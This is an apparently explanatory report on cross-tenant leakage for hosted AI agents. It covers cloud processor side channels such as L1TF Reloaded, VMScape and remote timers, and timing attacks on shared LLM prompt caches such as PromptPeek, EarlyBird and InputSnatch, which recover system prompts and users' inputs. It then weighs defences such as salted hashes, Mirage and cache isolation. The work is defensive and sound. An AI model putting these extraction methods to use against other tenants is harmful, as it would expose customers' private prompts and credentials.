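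The victim was a web service in a container that the researchers controlled. It signed messages with a deprecated version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Each signature uses a new secret number, and anyone who learns enough bits of these numbers across several signatures can calculate the private key. The attacking container ran on the same host but on a different core.

Zhao and colleagues tried this attack on 52 pairs of containers and detected a signal in 47. From ten signatures in each of those pairs, they recovered a median of 81% of the secret bits and an average of 68%, and about 3% of the recovered bits were wrong. The attack took 19 seconds on average once the two containers shared a host. They did not derive the private key from these bits, and cite earlier work for that last step.

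The attacker had two advantages. It could make the victim sign on demand by sending it requests, and it knew how the victim's library was laid out in memory, so it knew roughly where in the cache to look. Without knowledge of the layout, the share of searches that found the right place fell from 94.1% to 73.9%, and a successful search took three minutes instead of six seconds. Preparing to watch the whole cache took another 2.4 minutes, so an attacker who didn't know the layout would have needed more than five minutes.

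Other customers' activity made the attack harder but didn't prevent it. The best earlier methods took 10 to 24 times as long on Cloud Run as on a quiet machine, and at that pace the 2.4-minute preparation would have taken at least 14.6 hours. Serverless workloads typically stay on a host for minutes to tens of minutes, so the earlier methods could not have finished. In 2022 a provider called the attack impractical, which was true of the methods of the time, but within two years better methods had cut the time for the longest step by a factor of more than 300.

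Replacing the old library closes this particular leak, but the replacement must keep both its running time and its pattern of memory use independent of the secret. AWS points to its own encryption library, s2n-tls, whose running time does not depend on secrets in any way an attacker could observe. The library in the Cloud Run test also performed the same sequence of operations for a 0 as for a 1, so its total running time did not reveal the secret, but it still leaked because it fetched different instructions in the two cases.

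### Rain: reading another virtual machine

A second project, *Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, 2026), read data directly from another virtual machine by reviving a 2018 flaw called L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF). On older Intel processors, this flaw lets a virtual machine read any data in the cache closest to its core. Providers had responded by emptying that cache before a virtual machine resumes and by never letting two customers use one core at the same time, so that the cache would contain nothing worth stealing.

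The hypervisor still sometimes has to run on the same core. The researchers found a way to make it briefly load other data into the cache, including data from other virtual machines, which made it a confused deputy. They named the combined attack L1TF Reloaded.

On Google Cloud, the attack targeted the private key of a web server in another virtual machine. Anyone with that key can impersonate the website.

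| Conditions on Google Cloud | Runs that recovered the key | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly idle host | 25 of 28 | 14.2 hours | 16.2 hours |
| Heavy cache, disk and network traffic | 10 of 10 | 15.2 hours | 9.9 hours |

In the noisy runs, three extra virtual machines put load on the host while an outside server contacted the victim a hundred times a second. The difference between the two averages is small compared with the spread within each. The early part of an attack could take half an hour or three days, depending on chance.

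The attack read about one byte a second. About 5% of the bytes were wrong on AWS, compared with about half on Google's machines, because an undisclosed Google defence interfered. The researchers built in checks that caught errors during the attack, and every key they finished was correct. The attack required an affected Intel processor and full control of the attacker's own virtual machine, including its operating-system kernel, but no prior knowledge of the host's software or the victim.

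#### Whose machines the researchers used

The researchers ran every cloud test on a host they had rented for their own virtual machines alone, so that no one else's data was at risk. Google and AWS confirmed that these hosts use the same hardware and software as shared ones and differ only in which virtual machines the scheduler places on them. The result therefore shows what an attacker could do to another virtual machine on the same Google Cloud host, but not that an attacker could get onto the same host as a chosen victim.

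The placement studies only partly fill that gap. Their evidence for Google's ordinary virtual machines dates from 2014 and 2015, and the recent successes were on Cloud Run, a different product from the N1 virtual machines in the Rain tests. An attacker who will accept any victim has a much easier task, because a shared host normally already runs other customers' virtual machines.

#### What happened on AWS

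The same attack partly worked on AWS. The researchers read the hypervisor's data and learned that two other virtual machines were on the host, but they could not read data inside either one. AWS keeps customers' memory out of the range of addresses that its hypervisor can use, so the hypervisor could not load their data. In *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, sent to the companies that May, Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) judged customer data on Google Cloud to be "at direct risk". For AWS, they found weakened system security but no direct risk to customer data.

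*Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, AWS's public response by Saidi, states that data in virtual machines on AWS's current hypervisor is not at risk and that customers need take no action. The Rain tests support this, but they were limited. AWS did not tell the researchers exactly which memory it hides, and the researchers did not check every other place a customer's data might pass through, such as disk and network buffers. AWS also had a stake in the study, since CyberScoop reports that it sponsored part of the work.

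Google agreed that the attack was a direct threat to its customers and paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had ever given. Both companies installed a Linux patch that removes the hypervisor code the attack depended on. Google also began hiding sensitive memory from the hypervisor on processors with the L1TF flaw. These fixes block the published attack, but the flaw remains in the processors.

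### VMScape and remote timers

VMScape, which a team at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, exploits the processor's branch predictor. A virtual machine can leave misleading history in the predictor that then affects a program on the host. The usual target is QEMU, which imitates disks and other devices for virtual machines on many Linux hosts.

On an AMD Zen 4 processor, the attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes a second and recovered a disk encryption key. Briefly's *VMSCAPE Spectre vulnerability leaks cloud secrets* quotes a total time of 772 seconds, or about 13 minutes, from the researchers' paper, while OODA Loop's *VMScape* gives about 18 minutes. Both times are far shorter than Rain's, but the attack read the memory of a program on the host, whereas Rain read another tenant's virtual machine.

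According to Linux kernel documentation, the affected processors are the whole AMD Zen series, Hygon's family 0x18, and several Intel generations, including some Skylake and Cascade Lake parts as well as Alder Lake and newer. The documentation also warns that an ordinary program inside a virtual machine might use the host program to attack that machine's own kernel. This matters to a tenant who serves many principals. If Alder ran its hundred hauliers' sessions as separate programs inside one virtual machine, one haulier's agent might be able to harm another haulier without reaching the host's secrets.

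Linux now clears the branch predictor when control passes from a virtual machine to the host program. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown at about 1%, and Tenable's *CVE 2025 40300* says that workloads that switch often between virtual machine and host program will slow down the most. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says that the company's existing protections are enough once Linux applies them at this switch, and that some processors can use alternatives that may reduce the slowdown.

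The 2026 work concerns Cloudflare Workers, a platform that runs short scripts at data centres near their users without putting tenants in virtual machines. To start the scripts quickly, it places thousands of tenants' scripts in one operating-system process, where the JavaScript engine keeps them apart. Cloudflare knew that this design exposed tenants to Spectre attacks, so it denied scripts a precise clock, prevented them from running several threads at once, and moved suspicious ones into their own processes.

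In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) got around the missing clock by taking the time from another program over a network connection. On Cloudflare's live service, they used one of their own scripts to read a login token belonging to another of their scripts at up to 12 bits a second, with 99.16% accuracy. The best earlier attack on this platform leaked 120 bits an hour.

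For example, a 300-character token holds 2,400 bits, which would have taken 20 hours to read at the old rate but takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds at the new one. If the accuracy figure applies to each bit, about 20 bits would be wrong, so an attacker would have to read some of the token again.

Several of the researchers work for Cloudflare, which has since improved its detection and narrowed the range of memory that a script can reach while the processor works ahead. It also uses a processor feature that locks each tenant's memory with a separate protection key. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

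### Are these attacks impractical?

Zhao and colleagues report that AWS's security paper for EC2 ruled out last-level cache attacks as impractical. Vendors doubted that an attacker could reach a chosen victim, and Zhao and colleagues noted in their 2025 article a second belief, that other customers' activity would obscure the signal. VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind Rain, reports that security specialists have also argued that the attacks require rare expertise and leak data slowly and with many errors.

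Two studies contradict the belief that noise prevents these attacks. Zhao and colleagues collected their data on Cloud Run amid real customers' traffic. In Rain, the noise came from the researchers' own machines, but they deliberately made it severe, and the attack still worked every time.

The slow rate of leakage is a better argument, but it applies only to some kinds of theft. At a byte a second, copying a gigabyte of Alder's files would take more than thirty years. The web server's key was 2,048 bits, or 256 bytes, and reading it took up less than half an hour of the average run. An attacker with a stolen key may then be able to get the files through an ordinary login.

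These attacks still require considerable expertise, so a criminal who wants Alder's prices would probably try a stolen password first. The Rain researchers spent months on the work, including considerable manual effort to understand hypervisors whose exact versions Google and AWS had not revealed.

Nobody has reported a criminal using one of these attacks on a public cloud, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because providers may not detect them. Google and AWS told the researchers that their monitoring never detected L1TF Reloaded during several months of testing, even though they knew the testing was happening. Google had been running a system to watch for certain L1TF attacks since 2018.

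An attacker must also reach the victim, and the evidence that this is possible is strong for Cloud Run but thin for the N1 machines. Together, the results make it hard to keep calling these attacks impractical against small, valuable secrets on affected hardware, but they don't show that an average tenant faces such an attack.

AWS now relies more on removing the resources that tenants share than on attacks being impractical. It claims "very strong mitigations against the possibility of practical side-channel attacks", and the Rain tests, which failed to read customers' memory, support this claim for one of the most important mitigations. AWS also states that some sizes of virtual machine can share parts of the last-level cache, the resource that leaked on Cloud Run. Zhao and colleagues think that AWS and Microsoft may be susceptible to their methods, but they tested only Google.

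### Defences and what they cost

#### Separate cores

AWS pins tenants to separate cores, which removes the caches closest to the core as a source of leaks between them. The exception is its cheaper "burstable" instance types, where different customers may take turns on one core and the hypervisor clears what the previous customer left behind.

Rain got past this rule because a core can run two threads at once. While the hypervisor ran on one thread, the attacker's virtual machine was still active on the other. A provider can prevent this by pausing the second thread whenever the hypervisor runs, or by switching off the two-thread feature. Hertogh and colleagues say that both measures greatly reduce performance, and neither Google nor AWS was using either on the machines the researchers tested.

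Quarantine, a stricter design from some of the same researchers, runs the hypervisor on separate cores from customers' virtual machines. It would have stopped Rain. However, the published test results don't include its performance with more than one virtual machine on the host, which is the case that matters to cloud providers.

None of this protects the last-level cache, which the cores share by design. Processor makers could divide it between tenants, but Zhao and colleagues say this often needs complex hardware and slows programs considerably. Scrambling how memory maps onto the cache slows programs less but doesn't guarantee complete protection. A customer can avoid the problem by renting a virtual machine large enough to fill every core that shares a last-level cache. On a typical AWS host with two Intel processors, a virtual machine half the largest size is enough.

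#### Clearing the processor on switches

Clearing caches and predictors between tenants adds little overhead if the hypervisor does it selectively. The VMScape fix clears the predictor only when it matters, and Google and AWS were likewise emptying the L1 cache on only some switches back to a virtual machine, as Linux does by default.

Clearing removes data left by an earlier tenant, but it does not protect data that arrives while the attacker is already running. Rain relied on data arriving in this way.

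#### Keeping secrets out of the hypervisor's memory

Hiding customers' memory from the hypervisor has the best record of these defences. It protected AWS's customers from an attack invented after AWS adopted it, and Hertogh and colleagues rate its performance overhead as low.

Deciding what to hide is difficult because the hypervisor needs some memory to do its job, including buffers that carry every tenant's disk and network traffic. Its own data also remains readable and could help an attacker who later finds an ordinary software bug in the hypervisor.

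Removing vulnerable code one piece at a time is unreliable. In 2020, Google tried to remove all hypervisor code of the type that Rain later used, but the researchers still found one instance. The vulnerable pattern is a routine operation that programmers keep adding, and automatic tools can't find every case.

#### Retiring old processors

Newer Intel processors fix L1TF in hardware. On older ones, the only complete software fix is to turn off a feature that virtual machines need for speed. Cloud providers consider that too expensive, and they expect to keep their servers for many years. Google and AWS don't publish how many affected machines they still run, so Hertogh and colleagues counted product types instead. Affected processors may be used for 4 of AWS's 10 Intel-based general-purpose types and 4 of Google's 20.

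Choosing a virtual machine type that runs only on newer chips is a sensible precaution, but not a permanent one, because researchers still find new leaks. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) ran billions of automated measurements on six Intel and AMD processors to look for leaks across boundaries meant to prevent them. They rediscovered every known type of leak that their set-up could detect and found four new ones, one of which exposed one virtual machine's cached memory to another. AMD has published protections for the flaws it confirmed.

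### What a neighbour could take from an agent

An agent's sandbox can hold the credentials of the role it runs under, access tokens for tools, the documents it has read and the conversation so far. Contention attacks threaten few of these because they are best suited to keys that a program uses repeatedly in a way that affects its memory use. The Cloud Run attack also required the attacker to make the victim sign on request. Alder's agent takes instructions from Alder, so Birch has no obvious way to make it do this. Transient execution attacks are a greater concern because they can expose any of these items, even when no program is using them.

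None of the four attacks targeted an agent platform, but their timings can be compared with the AWS session limits of 15 minutes idle and eight hours in total.

| Attack | What it crossed | Reported time | Fit within an agent session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache leakage on Cloud Run | Containers on one host | 19 seconds, or over five minutes without knowing the library's layout | Fits easily |
| VMScape | Virtual machine to host program | About 13 to 18 minutes | Fits a session that stays busy |
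| Remote timers | Scripts in one process | About 3 minutes for a 300-character token | Fits easily |
| Rain on Google Cloud | Virtual machine to virtual machine | 14.2 hours on average | Too long on average, but see below |

The eight-hour limit gives less protection against Rain than the average of 14.2 hours suggests. About 10.9 of those hours went on groundwork that involved only the host and the attacker's own virtual machine, which an attacker could have finished before Alder's session began. The remaining 3.3 hours would fit inside a long session, but not inside the quick jobs that make up much of an agent's work. Once the session ends, the attacker has to start the search again, possibly on another host.

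Session limits can also restrain the attacker. If Birch's agent is attacking, its own sandbox disappears after eight hours. It may not control its kernel either, because a hosted platform normally supplies one. A dishonest customer who rents a full virtual machine faces neither limit, so Rain looks more practical for such a customer than for a hijacked agent inside a microVM. That customer would still need a provider that puts rented virtual machines and agents' microVMs on the same hosts.

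A stolen credential is useful only until it expires. AWS offers virtual machines temporary credentials that it replaces frequently. Suppose that Alder's agent holds one that lasts an hour. An attacker who needed 18 minutes to read it, as in the slower account of VMScape, would have at most 42 minutes to use it. With Rain, the credential would probably expire while the attacker was still searching for it, but an attacker who had already found the right place could read its replacement within half an hour. Short lifetimes therefore limit how long a stolen credential can be misused, but they do not prevent the theft. They also do not protect Alder's price, which stays valuable until the tender closes.

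Long-lived secrets, such as a web server's private key or a permanent password for an outside service, may stay valid for months, so even an attack that takes three days would be worthwhile. A vault like Anthropic's protects such secrets from the agent's own code, but it gathers many customers' secrets on machines that run continuously, which gives an attacker as much time as it needs. The case for newer processors and for hosts that no other tenant can use is strongest for these machines.

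## Leakage through shared prompt caches

Birch's agent and Alder's can run on different hosts and still send their prompts to the same model server, so the placement rules that hinder processor attacks don't separate them there. If the server reuses its work on one customer's prompt to speed up another's, Birch can learn something about Alder's prompts by sending prompts from an ordinary account and timing the responses.

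### Why a repeated opening is faster

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a prompt, it calculates two lists of numbers, the key and value vectors, and reuses them when it processes later tokens. This pass over the prompt, called prefill, ends when the model produces the first token of the reply. The delay between sending a prompt and receiving that token, called the time to first token, therefore consists mostly of queueing and prefill.

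A token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that open with the same 2,000 tokens therefore have identical vectors for those tokens, whoever sent them. A server can store the vectors from the first prompt in a prefix cache and reuse them for the second instead of computing them again.

The server needs a quick way to find a match. vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, cuts each prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens. It labels each block with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents, and feeds each hash into the next. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, gives the rule for a block size of $B$ as

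$$h_0 = H(\text{tokens}_{0..B-1}), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1},\ \text{tokens}_{jB..(j+1)B-1}).$$

Because $h_j$ contains $h_{j-1}$, a match on one block implies a match on every block before it. The server looks up the labels in order and recalculates everything from the first miss onward. If two prompts first differ at token 1,990, the server can reuse 124 blocks, but if they first differ at token 5, it can reuse none. SGLang, another popular server, stores prompts in a tree and can match them in units smaller than a block.

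Addagada measured how much time the cache saves, using vLLM and a seven-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. For a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the cache cut the time to first token from 149.6 milliseconds to 32.8. For 1,447 tokens, it cut the time from 104.1 milliseconds to 38.7. The effect also appeared on an Apple M4 chip running unrelated software, where the time for 781 tokens fell from 1,861 milliseconds to 173. The A100 times come from the server's counters, so they exclude the network delay a real customer would see.

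### What a fast reply gives away

The hash formula doesn't identify the customer, so a prompt from Birch can match Alder's blocks. The quick reply shows Birch that somebody recently sent the same opening, but not which tenant sent it. Birch can no longer learn this once the server has discarded the blocks.

The timing difference between cache hits and misses is sometimes too small to notice. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that it grows with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster graphics processors. It also shrinks on a busy server, where queueing hides the time saved. At high request rates, hits and misses were nearly indistinguishable for every model they tested.

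A busy server does little to hide cache hits if the provider reports them. Some providers state in each response how many input tokens came from the cache, because they charge less for those tokens. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) mainly used this count in its tests, which avoided the need to interpret noisy network timings.

### Three attacks

Three research groups independently showed that an attacker can extract information from such a cache. The PromptPeek attack, from *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses the order of replies. SGLang can serve the requests with the longest cached openings first, so an attacker can tell from the order which request matched the cache. The EarlyBird attack, from *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024), uses the time to first token. *InputSnatch* (2024) also uses timing, and covers both prefix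 caches and caches of finished answers.

| Attack on a prefix cache | Main setting | Reported success | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPeek | SGLang with a 13-billion-parameter model | 99% for all or part of a user's input when the template is known, 98% for a template when the input is known, 95% with neither | The server favours requests with long cached openings |
| EarlyBird | SGLang | 89.0% average accuracy in recovering system prompts | Timings studied in advance, and a stable connection |
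| InputSnatch | vLLM and similar servers | 62% for diseases, 13.5% for descriptions of symptoms | The attacker knows the prompt's template |

These percentages can't be used to rank the attacks, because the attackers started with different knowledge and had different goals. In the PromptPeek experiments, which simulated the other users on a single A100, an attacker who knew the template needed 60 requests to recover a person's gender, age, weight and height. EarlyBird needed about 111 requests for each recovered token. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) thought EarlyBird unlikely to threaten real services at the time, because it ran without network delay and used knowledge of the kinds of prompt it targeted. The InputSnatch figures, which Addagada quotes, do assume realistic limits on time and request rate.

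Later software has made part of this out of date. An attacker can most easily recover a text one token at a time when the server matches single tokens, and vLLM 0.26.0 no longer allows one-token blocks. Addagada gives EarlyBird's success rate against free text on that version as zero.

SGLang remains open to such attacks unless the operator adds a defence. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) reran EarlyBird on an undefended SGLang server in a narrower test, with one hidden token to find among 467 candidates. EarlyBird found 92.4% of targets on a model with 14 billion parameters, 33.4% on one with 8 billion and 6.2% on one with 1.8 billion. OptiLeak, a newer attack that uses reply order, succeeded in 67.6% to 81.8% of cases on the same three models. Smaller models therefore gave some protection against EarlyBird, which relies on timing, but not against OptiLeak.

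### Recovering a text and confirming a value

Large blocks make it much harder to recover unknown text. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and blocks of 16, an attacker who knows nothing about the next block faces

$$152{,}000^{16} \approx 10^{83}$$

possibilities, and a guess that gets 15 of the 16 tokens right looks the same as one that gets none.

Many business prompts are forms, however, and Addagada points out that an attacker who knows the form has far less to guess. If the only unknown is an eight-digit account number, there are at most $10^8$ possibilities. An attacker who wants to know whether someone has just asked about a particular account has only one possibility to check, whatever the block size. A defence that stops attackers from recovering text may therefore still let them confirm a suspicion.

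The chained hashes also limit which guesses Birch can confirm, because everything before the guessed value must match too. Alder's profit margin enters the prompt late, after search results and calculations that Birch hasn't seen, so Birch would struggle to confirm it. But if Alder's agent names the customer straight after a standard set of instructions, Birch could check whether anyone is preparing a bid for that customer.

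### Why agents are exposed

Providers generally cache only prompts above a minimum length, which excludes many short questions to a chatbot. Agents' prompts easily exceed it. Sun and colleagues collected 17 public openings that the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode place before a user's request. Each had between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that anyone could reproduce exactly, more than the minimums of 256 and 1,024 tokens that Sun and colleagues observed. Fifteen of the 17 contained no date, folder name or other detail that changes between runs.

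An agent's prompt starts with a long opening of instructions and tool descriptions that an attacker already knows, followed by private material such as tool results and customer records. Addagada considers agents and coding assistants more serious cases than free-text chat, where two customers rarely send the same opening. A coding assistant's prompt may also begin with a company's own source code, in which case the shared opening itself is secret.

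The agent loop probably also keeps this material in the cache longer. A full cache typically discards the entries that have gone unused the longest, and an agent that resends its whole context at every step keeps using its entries until the job ends.

### What providers share

In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 companies that sell access to models. They compared reply times for prompts that would be cached if the service used caching with reply times for new random prompts, and reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred million tests. They detected caching at 8 companies and caches shared across all users at 7: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, the cache shared across all users belonged to a model that turns text into numerical representations for search.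 The OpenAI chat model they tested shared its cache only within a customer's organisation, as did Anthropic's.

The other nine companies may have cached prompts without the test detecting it. DeepSeek, for example, reported cache hits in its responses, but its reply times did not measurably differ. Gu and colleagues informed the eight companies before publishing, and at least five made changes. OpenAI fixed the fault in its search model.

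Gu and colleagues could not extract whole prompts from these services, because they couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token and every test added their own text to the cache. In 2026, Sun and colleagues went a little further, recovering eight consecutive positions of a text that one of their own accounts had sent through a commercial service. This is still far from reading a stranger's prompt, since the text carried 16 bits of information, or four options per position.

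Providers now generally separate customers, but they draw the boundary in different places. Pennas and colleagues and Sun and colleagues give these divisions, mostly from the providers' own documents:

| Service | Who shares a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Everyone in one organisation |
| Anthropic, used directly | Everyone in one workspace, a subdivision of an organisation |
| Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Everyone in one organisation |
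| Azure OpenAI | Everyone under one subscription |
| Google Vertex AI | Everyone in one project |
| vLLM, run by the customer | Everyone, unless the operator changes the setting |

#### When a middleman shares one account

These boundaries separate the provider's customers, who may not be the principals. Many firms reach models through a relay, a company or program that forwards requests from many customers to model providers. If the relay sends every request under its own account, the provider treats all the relay's customers as one customer and lets them share a cache.

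Sun and colleagues tested five open-source relay programs, using OpenAI and Anthropic as the providers. By default, none of the programs gave each customer a separate provider account, and when customers shared an account, all five let one customer detect another's cached text. On OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, they found the same leak between accounts for 12 of the 28 model listings they tested, which carried 33.7% of the volume. The researchers controlled all the victim accounts.

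A hosted agent platform that buys model access under one account is in the same position as a relay, as is Alder if it sells its pricing agent to a hundred small hauliers. Alder could give each haulier its own Anthropic workspace, but Anthropic allows only 100 per organisation, so the 101st haulier would have to share one. OpenAI doesn't let customers buy extra organisations for themselves. A relay with more customers than it can separate this way has to mark each request with a customer identity that customers can't forge, and make sure the mark reaches the cache by every route a request might take.

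### Adding a secret to the hash

The most direct defence gives each tenant its own labels for the same text. The server mixes a salt, an extra value, into the first hash:

$$\sigma_p = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(p), \qquad h_0 = H(\sigma_p \,\|\, \text{tokens}_{0..B-1}).$$

Here $p$ is the tenant's identity, $K$ is a key that only the server holds, and HMAC is a standard way of combining the two so that nobody without the key can calculate the result. The symbol $\|$ means that one value follows the other. Every later hash depends on the first, so Alder and Birch no longer share any labels, even for identical prompts. Birch therefore can't use the cache to recover Alder's text or confirm a guess about it.

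With salts in place, none of the three attacks that Yan and Zhang ran succeeded on any of the three models they tested. This is better evidence than Addagada's simulations, in which attack success fell from 100% to 0%, because both of those figures follow from how the simulation works, as Addagada acknowledges.

The calculation adds about 1.3 microseconds to a request. The larger overhead is that the server must process and store common text separately for each tenant. vLLM added an optional salt after a public security notice in 2025, but the operator has to switch it on. The operator should also set the value, because a tenant who could choose a salt might choose another tenant's.

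A customer who can't change the server can get a similar effect by starting every prompt with the same long, random, secret string. Addagada notes that an identifier near the first token gives almost complete isolation. An attacker could easily copy a company name, and a new string for every request would prevent the customer from reusing its own cache.

#### Salting only the private part

If a platform places the same 2,000 tokens of instructions before every tenant's request, storing a separate copy for each tenant seems wasteful. Addagada proposes adding the salt at block $k$, where the prompts begin to differ:

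$$h_k = H(\sigma_p \,\|\, h_{k-1},\ \text{tokens}_k).$$

Blocks before $k$ keep their ordinary labels, which all tenants share. Chaining carries the salt into every block after $k$. For 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones, the server would process 8 blocks instead of 133, and Addagada estimates a time to first token of 41.2 milliseconds. The proportion of the saving kept is then

$$\frac{149.6-41.2}{149.6-32.8} \approx 92.8\%.$$

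With only 1,500 shared tokens, the estimate drops to 62.6%. Nobody has measured either figure in deployment. vLLM's salt setting doesn't let users choose where the salt goes. Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by replaying 5,713 recorded requests. In their replay, separating customers after the public part of the prompt raised the modelled cost by 1.7% to 2.5%.

Someone still has to decide where the public part ends. If the boundary falls one block too late, a customer's name may stay in the shared region. The method also leaves the instructions exposed, which is harmless for a template anyone can download but not for one that a company regards as a trade secret.

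### Sharing what looks safe

Other designs share one cache among all users but restrict some of its contents. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin et al., 2025) describes SafeKV, which keeps each new block private until a series of checks finds nothing sensitive in it. Fixed rules look for patterns such as phone numbers, a small language model examines what passes, and the main model settles doubtful cases. SafeKV handled up to 2.66 times as much work as full isolation and blocked more than 94% of attempts to tell cache hits from misses.

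Chu and colleagues accept that SafeKV may occasionally miss a sensitive block. The small model detected about 97% of sensitive content in ordinary test prompts, but its accuracy fell to around half on longer prompts where sensitivity depended on context. Agents' prompts are usually of this longer, context-dependent kind. SafeKV also monitors for suspicious reuse and makes a block private again if it detects any, but the paper describes the trigger inconsistently, as a rise in the number of different users per hit in one place and a fall in another.

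CachePrune (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) works on single tokens and can reuse harmless passages even when they appear in a different place. In one collection of prompts that included retrieved documents, users had written 8.8% of the text, and a detector marked 0.2% of the whole as sensitive. CachePrune cut the time to first token by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with no sharing. However, the cache can leak any sensitive token the detector misses, and an attacker may guess hidden words from the surrounding text. In a test, such guessing recovered 2.2% of these words exactly and 6.4% in meaning.

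Both designs are mainly meant to protect personal data. A detector that looks for names and card numbers would not normally mark "margin: 7%", which is what Alder wants to hide. Both accept custom rules, but Alder or its platform would have to write them in advance.

CacheSolidarity records which user created each block, without judging its content, and flags the block when a second user reuses it. From then on, other users can reuse the text up to the flagged point but not what the owner wrote after it. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower delay than with full isolation.

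CacheSolidarity has two gaps, both acknowledged in its paper. It doesn't protect a secret in the first block of a prompt, but at most 1.35% of prompts in four collections had one there. It also doesn't protect text that an attacker guesses correctly on the first try, before anyone else has reused it. This happened for 3.24% of prompts on average in the paper's simulation, where the attacker was a general language model filling in blanks. A competitor with one customer name in mind could do much better. CacheSolidarity therefore hinders an attacker who needs many guesses to recover a secret more than one who only wants to confirm a single guess.

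The defense also switches off when cache hits and misses take about the same time. That is reasonable if timing is the only signal, but not if the provider reports the number of cached tokens in every response.

### Delaying the reply

Mirage leaves the cache shared and hides the hit. When a request under attack would return too quickly, the server's gateway holds the reply for

$$\Delta = \max(0,\ \tau - t),$$

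where $t$ is the actual time to first token and $\tau$ is a time near the slow end of recent misses. It delays every later piece of the reply by the same amount, because a sudden burst of text would also reveal a hit. It shuffles replies that arrive together, which deals with attacks based on order. The graphics processor carries on with other work in the meantime.

Delaying every sensitive request would remove most of the benefit of caching, so Mirage adds delays only when it sees signs of an attack. An attacker has to try many continuations of the same opening to recover a text, while an ordinary user tries few. By default, Mirage lets a user's first new continuation of a sensitive opening through at full speed and delays later ones until the activity subsides. In the tests, an ordinary first request took 150 milliseconds and a request during an attack took 418. Each of the three attacks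 succeeded in at most 0.4% of cases.

Mirage doesn't delay the first request, so an attacker can use it to confirm a guess, as with CacheSolidarity. Yan and Zhang correctly argue that one request can't reveal a secret that is hard to guess, but this doesn't help when the attacker already has a good guess. A provider can reduce the allowance of undelayed requests to zero, but every sensitive request then takes about 417 milliseconds. Mirage also counts attempts separately for each logged-in user, so, like several of the placement rules, it depends on the provider's control over who can open accounts.

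A small timing signal remains under delay. A classifier given whole replies scored 0.99 and 0.98 on two models without delays, and 0.56 and 0.60 with them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As with CacheSolidarity, delays achieve little if the provider reports cached tokens.

### Isolation against sharing

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. They expect this to keep many of the benefits of caching because they think different users rarely send prompts with long matching openings. They didn't measure this, and Addagada also leaves for later work how much complete separation would reduce the benefits on real workloads.

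The people who favour sharing have measured it, and they report a wide range.

| Test | Increase in time to first token under isolation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters (Chu and colleagues) | 2.3% to 8.9% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters (Chu and colleagues) | 8.3% to 38.9% |
| DeepSeek, 14 billion parameters, public prompts (Yan and Zhang) | 44% to 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1, long conversations (Chu and colleagues) | 118% |

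Each of these teams was proposing an alternative to isolation, so each had a reason to choose workloads where isolation adds a lot of overhead. SafeKV reduced the overhead from 118% to about 34%.

The disagreement depends largely on how much text different tenants share. Chu and colleagues examined three collections of prompts, in which reuse between users ranged from 9.45% to 63.10% and reuse by the same user from 0% to 31.47%. None of these collections consisted of agents' prompts. Addagada identifies growing conversations, which resemble an agent's loop, as the largest source of reuse overall. Separate caches preserve all of that reuse.

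Suppose Alder's agent makes twelve requests in one job, each beginning with the platform's 2,119 tokens of instructions. With a separate cache, only the first request has to process those tokens from scratch. By Addagada's figures, this takes 117 milliseconds, or about 10 milliseconds per request when averaged over the job, which is a small delay to accept for hiding Alder's customers from Birch.

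Saving memory is a stronger reason to share. The PromptPeek paper puts the stored vectors at roughly one megabyte per token, though the amount depends on the model. At that rate, each tenant's copy of the instructions takes up about two gigabytes, and forty copies would fill an 80-gigabyte graphics processor, leaving no room for the model. Yan and Zhang found that under heavy load, a server with a shared cache sustained about 1.6 times the throughput of an isolated one. A platform with many small tenants and one long, public template therefore has good reason to share the template and separate everything after it. Sharing helps much less when tenants write their own instructions.

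### Caches that match by meaning

Some applications also store finished answers in a semantic cache. The cache converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns a stored answer if an earlier question was similar enough. For example, "suggest a funny film" might get the answer stored for "recommend a comedy film" without the model running again.

Salts don't protect a semantic cache, because it matches questions by meaning instead of by hash, and similar questions remain similar whatever salt accompanies them. The attacker also doesn't need the exact wording of a victim's question. Song and colleagues distinguished hits from misses in the open-source GPTCache with 81.4% accuracy from one attempt and 95.4% from five. InputSnatch extracted between 43% and 100% of its targets across thirteen legal subjects.

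A hit here avoids generating a whole reply, so the time difference is easier to detect. In tests by Yan and Zhang, it ranged from about 70 to 450 milliseconds. Without a defence, their attacker could tell whether someone had asked about a given medical topic 99.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A version of the Mirage defence reduced this to between 46.8% and 54.1%. The test covered only 40 topics, fewer than a public service would handle.

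Song and colleagues suggest removing private details from a question before the cache looks for similar questions. This step added about 4% overhead in early tests. Addagada recommends a separate index for each tenant but hasn't measured the overhead.

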